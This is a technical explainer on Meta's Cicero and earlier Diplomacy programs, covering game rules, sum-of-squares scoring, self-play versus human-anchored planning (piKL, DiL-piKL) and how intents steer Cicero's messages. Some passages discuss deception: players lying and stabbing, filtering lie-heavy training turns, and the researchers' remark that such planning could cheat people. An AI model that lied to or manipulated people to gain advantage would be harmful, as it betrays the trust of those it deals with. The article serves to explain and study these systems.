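# Meta's Cicero: planning with human partners in the game of Diplomacy

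## The game of Diplomacy and the question of narrow planning

Cicero is a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their pieces at the same time. Researchers at Meta built it and entered it in an online league in 2022, where it finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Its opponents were not told that they were playing a program. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, published in Science that December. Cicero has two main parts. A language model writes the messages to other players. A planner predicts what those players will do, chooses Cicero's moves, and gives the language model the planned moves that each message has to fit.

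Strong game-playing programs existed long before Cicero, but most dealt with a board, a deck of cards or a simulated battlefield. Cicero's planner had to deal with people, because under the rules of Diplomacy a player can gain very little alone.

### The board and the orders

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, and each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain a supply centre. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

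Every power starts with three centres except Russia, which starts with four. The other twelve belong to nobody at first, and players usually capture them in the opening years. Even a player who took all twelve would have only 15 or 16, so an outright win always requires taking centres from another player.

Players need centres to keep units on the board, because once a year they adjust their armies and fleets to match the number of centres they control. All units have the same strength, and a region holds only one at a time. The game uses no dice, and chance plays a part only when players draw their countries, according to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current official rulebook.

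A game year has two main turns, spring and fall, and a short winter turn for adding or removing units. On a main turn, each player secretly writes one order for each of their units: hold in place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or (for fleets) carry an army across water. All players then reveal their orders at the same time. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give an average of 26 legal orders per unit in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. At that rate, a player with three units has about 17,600 possible combinations of orders, and a player with ten has about 140 trillion. Each player's six opponents are choosing their own orders on the same turn.

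### Why a player rarely advances alone

The support order forces players to talk. In an example from the rulebook, a French army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy, where a German army is holding. With one unit on each side, the strengths are equal and neither army moves. If a second French army, in Gascony, gives up its own move to support the attack, France has two units against one, so the German army has to retreat and the army from Marseilles takes its place. If Germany also had a supporting army in Munich, the count would be two against two and the attack would fail.

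A player starts with three or four units and has neighbours on several sides, so they seldom have enough spare units to win these contests alone. But another player's units can also give support. An English army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, could support the French attack in place of the army in Gascony, and France would break through with only one army of its own.

The arrangement can easily fail. England's order has no effect unless it names the exact move, Marseilles to Burgundy, so France must disclose its plan beforehand. A third player can cancel the support by attacking the army in Belgium from another region. England may also choose not to order the support.

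The rules don't require players to keep their promises. Players may say anything before they write their orders, and Renegade Game Studios includes a lie in one of the diagrams that teach movement. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, so Germany orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army holds instead, and neither German unit can move. Players call it a stab when someone attacks a player they promised peace or help.

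In an introduction for newcomers, Meta AI compares Diplomacy to a combination of Risk, poker and the television show Survivor. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes the game as designed so that a player is unlikely to win without help from others, though only one player can win in the end.

In full-press Diplomacy, players can send each other private, free-form messages. The no-press version allows no messages, so players can signal only through their orders. They can still cooperate, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked, but they cannot explain a plan or ask for a favour.

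### Five-minute turns and squared centres

In face-to-face games, the rulebook allows half an hour of negotiation before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Cicero played in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, which allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn so that a game fitted into two hours. Players wrote to one another in private pairs and could not send messages during retreats or winter turns.

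The games ended after 1908 if nobody had won by then. With two main turns in each of the eight years, a player had sixteen rounds of negotiation, or at most eighty minutes, to deal with six others. The fixed ending also gave players less reason to keep promises in the fall of 1908, because nobody could retaliate on a later turn.

Most games end without an outright winner, so the scoring rule for unfinished games matters a great deal. An outright winner takes 100% and everyone else gets nothing. Otherwise the league used sum-of-squares scoring. If player *i* holds *C<sub>i</sub>* centres at the end, that player's score is

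$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, or 14.3%. That is the par against which researchers judge a program, and *DipLLM* (2025), a later study of a Diplomacy-playing language model, still uses it.

*Tournament Scoring* (2020), a hobby writer's guide, works through a game that ended with four survivors. The table gives the actual result, the result if England had taken one more centre from Russia, and (by the same formula) the result if Russia had taken one from England.

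| Player | Centres | Score | Centres if England takes one from Russia | Score | Centres if Russia takes one from England | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 12 | 45.9% | 13 | 52.5% | 11 | 39.0% |
| Russia | 9 | 25.8% | 8 | 19.9% | 10 | 32.3% |
| Turkey | 8 | 20.4% | 8 | 19.9% | 8 | 20.6% |
| Italy | 5 | 8.0% | 5 | 7.8% | 5 | 8.1% |

In the actual result the squares are 144, 81, 64 and 25, which total 314, so England's share is 144/314, or 45.9%. A plain proportional rule would have given England 12/34, or 35.3%, so squaring favours the leader. Under squaring, one extra centre is worth more than six percentage points to England.

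The rows for Turkey and Italy show that neither player gains or loses a centre, yet both do slightly better when Russia beats England than when England beats Russia. Both therefore have a reason to help Russia, which gives Russia a reason to ask them.

The scoring rule also affects what counts as playing well. Under draw-size scoring, the other common system, the four survivors would each have taken 25%, and England's thirteenth centre would have been worth nothing unless it led to a win. *Tournament Scoring* criticises sum-of-squares scoring for making players pursue centres and a wide lead over the next player at the expense of playing for the win. A program that maximises this score is playing the league's version of the game, which differs slightly from Calhamer's.

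### The parts of a game-playing program

A handful of machine-learning terms describe nearly every program that plays Diplomacy.

A policy assigns a probability to each action a player might take in a given position. For the German army in Burgundy, a policy might put 70% on holding, 20% on moving to Paris and 10% on everything else. In practice, each probability applies to a whole set of orders, with one order for each of the player's units.

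A value function is a learned estimate of each player's final score from a given position. Instead of playing out every possible future to the end, the program looks a little way ahead and uses the value function to estimate how good the resulting position is. Cicero's value function predicts each of the seven players' shares under the squares rule.

Programs can acquire policies in two ways. An imitation model learns from records of human games to predict what people did or wrote, a method the research papers also call behavioural cloning. It picks up human mistakes as well as conventions, because it is trained to predict what people chose rather than what would have served them best. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself, without human partners, and can discover moves that no person has tried.

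A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the words that come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. On its own, it produces a message that a person might have sent at that point. Prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the message is true or that sending it is a good idea.

A best response is the action with the highest expected score, given a prediction of what everyone else will do. For instance, Gray and colleagues built a test opponent that computed a best response to an imitation model's policy.

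In the Burgundy example, suppose France's program estimates a final score of 20% if the attack succeeds, 12% if it fails, and 15% if the army stays at home. If England really gives its support with probability *p*, the attack is worth 12 + 8*p* per cent, which beats staying at home when *p* is above 0.375. The best response is therefore to attack if the predicted policy for England puts the probability of support at 50%, and to stay if it puts it at 30%.

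A message from England can therefore be useful to France if it is good evidence about *p*. France can also benefit from sending a message, because it may change what England does. The numbers are invented, but for any program that plans in full-press Diplomacy, the choice of move depends on another player's intentions, which messages can change.

### Why talk has no value in chess

Chess lacks this side of planning. White would only want to say something to change Black's next move if the change helped White, and whatever helps White hurts Black. Black therefore does best to ignore what White says, and since White can work this out too, White has no reason to speak.

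The same reasoning applies to Go and two-player poker. Poker players have hidden cards and do bluff, but they bluff by betting, which puts money at risk. A spoken claim about one's cards risks nothing, so an opponent has every reason to disregard it. Talk can unsettle human players at the card table, but a program can reach the top level without using it. Bakhtin and colleagues distinguish Diplomacy from the earlier successes in chess, Go and poker on this basis, writing that communication "has no value" in those games.

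*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation between people and machines, sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. In games at one end, whatever is good for one player is good for the others. Games at the other end, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, are pure conflict, and cooperation is impossible. A wide range of games in between involve both shared and conflicting interests. Games of pure conflict almost always have only two players, because a third usually gives some pair a reason to work together, if only against the remaining player.

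Diplomacy falls between pure cooperation and pure competition. Gray and colleagues can call it a zero-sum game because its scores add up to a fixed total, but two of the seven players can still gain at the expense of a third, as Turkey and Russia could at England's.

Games with more than two players do not always require the players to talk to one another. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a program reached superhuman strength in multiplayer poker through self-play alone. Poker may offer few chances to cooperate, they suggest, while Diplomacy offers them every turn.

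### Five ways to be narrow

A chess program can look far ahead and beat every human player, yet be unable to do anything except play chess. It needs to consider only the moves its opponent might make, and it acts on the world only by moving pieces. This is reassuring, because if planning ability were always this narrow, people could build very strong planners for single tasks and rely on the limits of each task to contain them.

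But the evidence comes from an unusual kind of game. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* includes a rough, keyword-based count of the multi-agent research that different fields cite. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, around 10 to 15% of those citations were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Because the record draws so heavily on chess, Go and poker, we can't learn much from it about planners whose task involves other people's trust.

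Diplomacy makes a better test because it is a narrow game that still depends on dealing with other people. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), an earlier study of the version without messages, compares the game's level of abstraction to that of chess and checkers, and calls it doubtful that real situations would reduce to anything so simple. It also notes that players of the full game communicate both to broker deals and to misrepresent their intentions, and it proposes such games as a sandbox for studying manipulation.

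Bakhtin and colleagues write that any manipulation through Cicero's planned moves is limited to plans in a board game, but that one can imagine the same technique being used to teach someone a skill or cheat them out of money.

Whether a planner of this kind is still narrow depends on what the word means, and it has at least five meanings that are easy to run together:

- A planner is narrow in subject matter if it can represent and reason about only one field, such as the positions on a particular board.
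- It is narrow in its means of acting if it can do only a few kinds of thing, none of which has effects outside the task.
- Its time horizon is narrow if it weighs consequences only up to some near limit, such as the end of a turn or of a game.
- Its objective is narrow if the only result it works towards lies inside the task, as a final score does.
- Its skill is narrow in transfer if what it has learned is of little use for any other task.

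A trained chess program, which plans only to the end of the game, is narrow in all of these respects, so the meaning of "narrow" seems obvious there. Other planners can be narrow in some respects and broad in others. A telephone fraudster has one objective, money, and one means of acting, talk. But the fraudster may have to talk about anything the victim brings up, and someone who is good at this could also do well in sales or politics.

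## 2019 to mid-2022: why self-play failed with human partners, and planning anchored to human play

Long before Cicero, researchers wrote Diplomacy programs that could negotiate. In *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (1988), Kraus and Lehmann described a program that could propose deals to other powers, evaluate theirs, and either explain its intermediate goals to potential allies or hide them. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) describes Diplomat's five modules, which resemble a government: a Prime Minister, a Ministry of Defense, a Foreign Office, a Headquarters and Intelligence. According to that paper, Diplomat consistently played better than human players. Hobbyists later built a shared platform called DAIDE, where programs negotiate in a formal language with 14 levels. A program at level 20, for example, can propose peace, alliances and orders.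 In all of these programs, a person had to write the rules for whom to trust and what to offer.

### Learning from human games

Albert, by Jason van Hal, was the strongest rule-based program until Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, replaced the rules with a neural network. Their program, DipNet, is an imitation model trained on 156,468 human games. Most of the games were full-press, but the records left out the messages, so DipNet saw only positions and orders.

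DipNet takes in the board and the previous turn's orders, which hint at who is allied with whom. It then generates an order for each unit in turn, using the orders it has already generated, so that a support order can match the move it supports. On games outside its training data, it correctly predicted 61% of the orders for single units when given the correct orders for the units before them, and 23.5% of players' complete sets of orders.

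Researchers often compare two Diplomacy programs by putting one copy of the first in a game with six copies of the second. DipNet won 29% of its games against six copies of Albert, while Albert won 6% against six copies of DipNet.

Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by self-play, with rewards for capturing centres and for the final result. By one measure it became stronger: a single self-play copy won 14% of games against six copies of the original, while a single original won 6% against six self-play copies. They also measured how often players supported another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning that the move or defence would have failed without it. The last column of the table below is the product of these two figures.

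| Players | Supports that went to another power | Effective share of those | Effective supports for others, per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

People support each other about equally often with and without messages, but the support is three times as likely to matter when they can talk. After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often than before, but its support was about half as likely to matter.

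A clash with human habits can't explain that decline, because all seven players in the program's games were copies of the same model. Paquette and colleagues compare the decline to an older finding that simple reward-based training fails to produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. So by 2019 there was a sign that self-play could damage cooperation, but no clear explanation.

Gray and colleagues kept the human data and added planning. Their program, SearchBot, imitates the better players in 46,148 games from webDiplomacy. On each turn it takes the most probable sets of orders for each of the seven players, usually five sets for every unit that player has, and simulates the coming turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation it updates the regret of each set, which is a running total of how much better that set would have done than the player's current policy. In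 the next simulation, each player chooses among the sets with positive regret, with probability proportional to that regret. This method is called regret matching.

SearchBot searches only over the current turn's orders, and its list of candidate moves comes from human games. To score an outcome, it plays out another two or three turns as its imitation model of human play predicts, then applies a value function also learned from human games. In 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, it averaged a score of 26.6%, where an even share among seven players would be 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players.

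### Superhuman against one opponent

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games, starting from random networks and using only self-play. In each position, DORA used regret matching to find a set of policies that were roughly best responses to one another, then trained its own policy and value function towards the result. Randomly chosen sets of orders are almost never good, so DORA tried small local changes to the orders it already favoured and kept those that did better.

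The team first tested this method on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which uses the same map and nearly the same rules. They invited several of the version's top players and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which players consider much harder to play. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own randomised choices. Twenty-six games is a small sample, but the margin is large enough to call DORA superhuman at this version.

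However, the researchers trained another program solely to defeat a fixed copy of DORA, and it won 90.5% of the time.

In the seven-player game, a DORA agent trained by the same method scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, below the 14.3% expected among equal players. A lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. This suggests that DORA was not simply the weaker player, because SearchBot should then have done well against six copies of it.

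Two training runs of DORA used the same method and amount of training but different random starts. One copy from either run still scored only 3 to 8% among six copies from the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version that started from human games and kept taking its candidate moves from the imitation model during training. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

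All the opponents in these seven-player tests were programs. A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested DORA against people by entering a retrained copy in a tournament, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Over 50 games, each with one program and six people, it averaged a score of 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. That is about what an average participant would score, but a big drop for a method that had beaten the best players one-on-one.

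### Why two players are different from seven

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which nobody can raise their expected score by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy gives each player a guarantee.

Suppose White and Black are playing an equilibrium of a balanced game, so that each expects half the points. By definition, Black can't raise its expected score by switching to another policy. The points always add up to the same total, so White's expected score can't fall if Black switches. White can therefore use the same policy against any opponent, even an unknown one, and still expect at least half the points. Certain self-play algorithms converge to such a policy if they have enough computing power. A game may have several equilibria, but in the two-player case they all give a player the same expected score.

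With seven players, the argument fails because one player's loss, unlike Black's, isn't necessarily a gain for every other player. If England changes its policy, England and France may both lose points to Turkey. France's equilibrium policy protects France only if the other six players also follow theirs.

Cooperation also creates many incompatible equilibria. Suppose France and England both gain if either takes Burgundy from Germany, which requires one to attack and the other to support. Either assignment of roles is stable, because neither player gains by changing orders alone. But if each follows the arrangement in which it attacks, the two armies attack Burgundy separately and neither gets in.

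A program that trains against copies of itself will settle on one convention, but nothing in its training indicates which one people use. If a game had ten independent two-way choices of convention, there would be 1,024 possible sets, each of which would work perfectly among players who share it. More computing power wouldn't help, because the program already plays its own conventions well. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since programs that invented a way of talking by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

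This account fits the results for DORA, including the failure of two DORAs to cooperate. The 2021 paper presents those results as evidence for the account, not proof, and some of DORA's weakness may have had more ordinary causes. Training for seven players was so slow that the researchers used a smaller network than in the two-player game. One of the three expert players who later reviewed DORA's tournament games noted easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. But poor tactics wouldn't explain why SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

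### piKL: a price on departing from human play

Starting self-play from an imitation model helps, but Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2022 that the program still drifts away from human conventions as training goes on. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced piKL, a planning algorithm that instead uses the imitation model every time it plans a move. The imitation model's policy serves as an anchor policy, and piKL penalizes departures from it.

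Write π for the policy a player is considering, τ for the anchor policy, and *u* for the expected score. piKL gives that player the utility

$$U(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far π is from τ. It is zero when the two are identical and large when π puts a lot of probability on actions that people rarely choose. The anchor strength λ determines how heavily the planner is penalized for this difference. If λ is zero, the planner maximizes only its score, and if λ is very large, it copies the imitation model.

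If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of action *a* against the other players' policies, we can find the best π by ordinary calculus. Maximising *U* while keeping the probabilities summed to one requires *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) to be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

So the planner starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the expected score.

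Suppose people in some position choose a safe move 80% of the time and a bolder one 20% of the time, and that the expected scores are 0.10 and 0.14. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 × *e*<sup>1</sup> = 2.17 and 0.2 × *e*<sup>1.4</sup> = 0.81, which gives probabilities of about 73% and 27%, so the planner plays the bolder move only slightly more often than people do. With λ = 0.01, it plays the bolder move about 93% of the time. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.029.

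At λ = 0.1, always playing the bold move would raise the expected score to 0.14 but incur a penalty of 0.16, for a utility of −0.02. The 73/27 mixture has a utility of 0.11.

Expected scores depend on what the other players do, and they are choosing at the same time. piKL therefore works out all seven policies together:

1. For each player, it draws up to 30 of the most likely sets of orders from the imitation model.
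2. Each simulated player picks one of its candidates at random, according to its current policy.
3. For every candidate, piKL looks up the score it would have earned against the other players' picks, using the value function on the resulting position, and updates that candidate's average score *Q*(*a*).
4. It recalculates each player's policy from the new averages and the anchor policy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, and then averages each player's policy over all the rounds.

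The program draws its own orders from its averaged policy and uses the other six averages to predict its opponents' orders. Averaging helps because the policies in single rounds can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The formula in step 4 has an extra term that keeps the policy from overreacting while the averages are still based on few rounds:

$$\pi^{t}(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

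Here *t* counts the rounds, and κ shrinks towards zero as they accumulate, which leaves the simpler formula above.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay* also proves a limit on how far the averaged policy can end up from the anchor. In the long run, the KL term is at most *D*/λ, where *D* is an upper bound on the score. This limit is loose in practice. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which would allow the planner to always play a move that people choose once in 22,000 games. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether piKL stays close to human play.

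The researchers tested piKL on 226 human no-press games and in matches against six copies of the imitation model. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and was about 6% better at predicting human orders.

They also put piKL into a mixed pool of eight programs, where it averaged 32.9% with λ = 0.001. The same search without the anchor averaged 31.3%, and the imitation model alone averaged 7.9%. In this pool, most of the strength came from search, and the anchor added little. But search without the anchor still drew its candidate moves and value function from human games, so the comparison doesn't measure how a planner would do with no human data.

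In chess and Go, anchored search predicted human moves slightly better than imitation alone. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the gain was smaller for weaker players, plausibly because strong players look ahead more and a model that also looks ahead predicts them better than one that only copies past moves. This matters for Diplomacy because the same search can both choose moves and predict what people will do.

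### Not knowing what kind of player one faces

Using a single λ assumes that every player is equally attached to human habits. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution over several values and called the result DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". In each round of the calculation, every simulated player draws a λ at random before choosing a policy. Each λ can be read as a type of player. A high-λ player mostly does what people usually do in that position, a low-λ player goes for the best score, and nobody knows beforehand which type they are facing.

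On most turns, the program gives equal probability to λ values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. In the example above, players of these types would choose the safe but weaker move 73%, 7%, 0% and 0% of the time. The prediction for a player of unknown type is the average, about 20%.

A single λ of about 0.014 would give the same 20%, but the two models differ when the stakes are higher. If the usual move is worse by 0.30 instead of 0.04, the single λ gives a probability of about four in a billion that a player makes this mistake. The mixture still gives 4%, because a quarter of players are of the most habitual type, and that type makes the mistake about one time in six. People sometimes make terrible moves out of habit, and a planner that treats this as impossible will misjudge positions where it happens.

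The program uses the mixture only to predict how other players will behave. It chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001 on every turn but the first. At that setting, an expected gain of 0.014 percentage points is enough to cancel a four-to-one human preference for another move, so the anchor barely restrains the program's own play. Human play limits its choices mainly through the candidate list, which contains at most 30 sets of orders.

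On the first turn, the program uses higher values and plays with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and closer to human ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues then brought self-play back in a program they named Diplodocus. They used DORA's training method but replaced regret matching with DiL-piKL, using an anchor policy learned from human games that stayed fixed throughout training. Copies of the program could now improve by playing one another, while most of the simulated players still partly followed human conventions. The value function now learned to estimate how a position would turn out among competent, human-like players.

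### The no-press tournament

The researchers trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low learned among simulated players with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High among players with λ of 0.01 or 0.1, so Diplodocus-High's training stayed closer to human play. For comparison, they also entered DORA and BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the imitation model.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, whom the researchers recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. Every game had six people and one program, and each of the four programs played 50 games. The players were anonymous and knew that one of the seven was a program, but not which one, which kept them from ganging up on it. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion.

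Turns lasted five minutes, and games ended at a random point from 1909 onwards. The contractor running the games ended many of the first 80 or so too early, until the researchers noticed.

Of the 43 participants who played at least five games, the table shows the highest-ranked and DORA. Elo ratings adjust for the strength of a player's opponents and, here, for the country the player was assigned. The margins are one standard error.

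| Rank | Participant | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues note that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. They conclude that it plays at least at expert level in this group. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

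That gap is the best evidence that DORA played worse with people because it lacked human data. All four programs used the same network architecture, learned through self-play and searched before they moved, but only DORA trained without human games. Even BRBot, whose training opponents only imitated people, averaged ten points more than DORA. Search mattered a great deal, since imitation models without it are weak players. But DORA couldn't have learned from any amount of search which of many workable conventions its human partners were using.

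Recorded human play may not be the only possible source. Other researchers had trained programs to cooperate with people without human data, with some success in simpler games, but by 2022 nobody had made such a method competitive with people in a game as large as Diplomacy.

Three expert players also reviewed games by the four programs without knowing which was which. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak".

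Their comments on DORA are more consistent and describe a failure to predict people. One expert noticed that it didn't account for vindictiveness. In a game as Turkey, for example, it kept moving as if Russia would not attack. Another criticised it for attacking too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. BRBot's problem was that it used its support orders to signal friendship to every neighbour at once, which one expert thought was no better than signalling to nobody.

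The expert who praised Diplodocus-Low most also noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and so sometimes lost the goodwill it had just built. This is to be expected from a planner that compares only the coming turn's orders and uses a value function to estimate everything after that.

Diplodocus's anchor policy also predicted human play from the board alone, without accounting for anything players had promised. The same expert found that Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperating, a style that many good no-press players share, and predicted that it "will not hold up in press games". Meta's researchers made Cicero's anchor policy depend on the conversation as well as the board, as Bakhtin and colleagues describe in the Science paper.

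## 2022: how Cicero's messages were tied to its planned moves

Cicero repeated the same cycle many times in each five-minute negotiation. It used the board and its own conversations to predict every player's move, meaning a full set of orders for that player's units. Its planner refined these predictions with a version of piKL, then chose one move for Cicero and another to propose to the player it was about to message. These two moves formed the core of the intent. The language model wrote candidate messages to fit the intent, and filters discarded those that looked nonsensical, contradicted the plan or seemed likely to hurt Cicero's position. Cicero planned again after each message it sent or received, and when time ran out it played the last move it had planned.

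Meta's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), gives an example. If Cicero is playing France and the plan has England supporting a French attack on Burgundy, the language model might write, "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" The moves come from the planner, while the language model adds the greeting, the wording and the choice to ask a question.

Researchers had separated strategy from wording before Cicero. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) describes a bargaining program in which a parser reduces each incoming message to a short code, such as one for an offer of 15 dollars. A manager picks a code for the reply, and a generator turns that code into a sentence. Cicero used the game's orders as its codes, so a planner could evaluate them by simulating the turn.

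### The language model

The team used records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 include messages, about 12.9 million in all. The researchers started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already trained on internet text. They trained it further to predict each message in those games.

For every message, the model received the sender's earlier conversations with all six other players, the current position, recent orders, and the time since the last message, all as text. It also received the sender's rating as one of five bands. During play, the team always set the rating to the top band so that the model would imitate better players.

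A model with only these inputs writes what a good player might plausibly write, but has no access to what the planner has chosen. It may offer support that Cicero is not going to give, or propose an illegal move. The researchers therefore added the intent as another input. If *y* is the message, *x* is everything listed above and *z* is the intent, the model learns the probability

$$p(y \mid x, z)$$

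by adjusting its parameters to make the messages that people really wrote as probable as possible. Once it has learned to use *z*, a planner can supply a different *z* and get a different message. But this only works if each human message in the training data comes with an intent that matches it.

### Labelling the messages

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves that its sender and recipient would most likely make if no further conversation followed. The intent covers the current turn and some way beyond it.

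The game records contain messages and orders but don't show which orders a message was about. The moves that the two players made at the end of the turn would be the simplest labels but poor ones, because players lie and later messages change their plans.

The paper illustrates the second problem with an exchange between England and France. England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support it there. By the end of the turn, France has ordered the army to Holland, but England's first message was about the army staying in Belgium.

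Lies would do more damage, because the language model could learn to deceive from them. Suppose a human player promises to support France into Burgundy and then attacks France. Labeling the promise with the attack would teach the model that promising support is suitable when planning an attack. Using the promised support as the label instead makes the same message an example of how to offer support when planning to give it.

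To get labels that matched what messages were about, the researchers trained a second model, the intent model, to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation. They first removed turns on which someone had probably lied. Nobody had marked the lies in the records, so the researchers looked for turns that were likely to provoke an accusation. They took an early version of the language model, without intents, and calculated how likely it was to produce messages such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the following turn. The "lie score" of a turn is

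$$L = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

where *M* is the list of accusations, *D<sub>t</sub>* is the conversation during the turn, and *s<sub>t+1</sub>* is the position after it. The sum is the probability that player *i* would send one of the accusations to player *j*, and the score takes the pair of players for which it is highest. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This method probably misses lies that the victim would not notice, but the intent model only has to learn what usually follows a message, so it can tolerate some remaining lies.

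When the intent model labelled a message, it used the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan couldn't affect the label. It used all of the sender's conversations to predict the sender's move, but only the conversation between the two players to predict the recipient's.

The researchers also added two invented messages after the real one, in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." Without them, the model might predict that the players would not carry out a proposal, and the label would omit the moves proposed in the message. The labels therefore differ slightly from the definition of an intent, because they predict what the players would do if both had just agreed, rather than if they had stopped talking.

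In the exchange about Belgium, the label for England's opening question correctly shows the North Sea fleet supporting Belgium and the French army holding there.

The team wrote down the orders in 194 messages by hand and tested the labels against them. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", for example, the correct order is for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A label passed if it contained the orders in the message. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above, and the last column is calculated from the percentages.

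| Version of the intent model | Labels that passed | Approximate failures out of 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% | 45 |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% | 25 |
| With the invented agreement messages | 93% | 14 |
| Without the turns most likely to contain lies | 97% | 6 |

The test is small, and it ignores a label's orders for units that the message never mentions, so passing it doesn't require the whole label to be right.

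Once the intent model was finished, the researchers used it to label the human messages, then trained the language model on the result. In their sample training input, which uses computer-written dialogue, Turkey is writing to Austria in the fall of 1902. The intent lists orders for Turkey's four units and Austria's five, a new Austrian army for the winter, and both players' orders for the following spring. Turkey asks only for support into the Ionian Sea, and explains that it can't have Italy in the Aegean. The intent includes the support but not the explanation, so the language model has to learn from human examples which orders to mention and what reasons to give for them.

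### Intents from the planner

During play, the planner replaced the intent model as the source of *z*. Cicero's own part of the intent was always the single move it would have played if the turn had ended then, and the language model received that move whichever player the message was for. If Cicero had instead drawn its orders at random from a policy, as the no-press programs did, it might have told France about one move and then played another.

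The recipient's part was a move that would help Cicero and that the recipient seemed reasonably likely to make. For the next turn's moves, the team used an imitation model instead of the planner, partly to save time and partly because the next position was so uncertain. So if Cicero offered help for next spring, its planner had not evaluated whether giving it was a good idea.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how changing the intent affects Cicero's messages in an early position where it is playing England. They gave the language model three different plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia under each. The messages are paraphrased here.

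| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Belgium with French and German support, and Norway without threatening Russia | Would France support the move to Belgium? | Would Germany support it? France is going to fall | How will Germany open? England may have a chance at Belgium |
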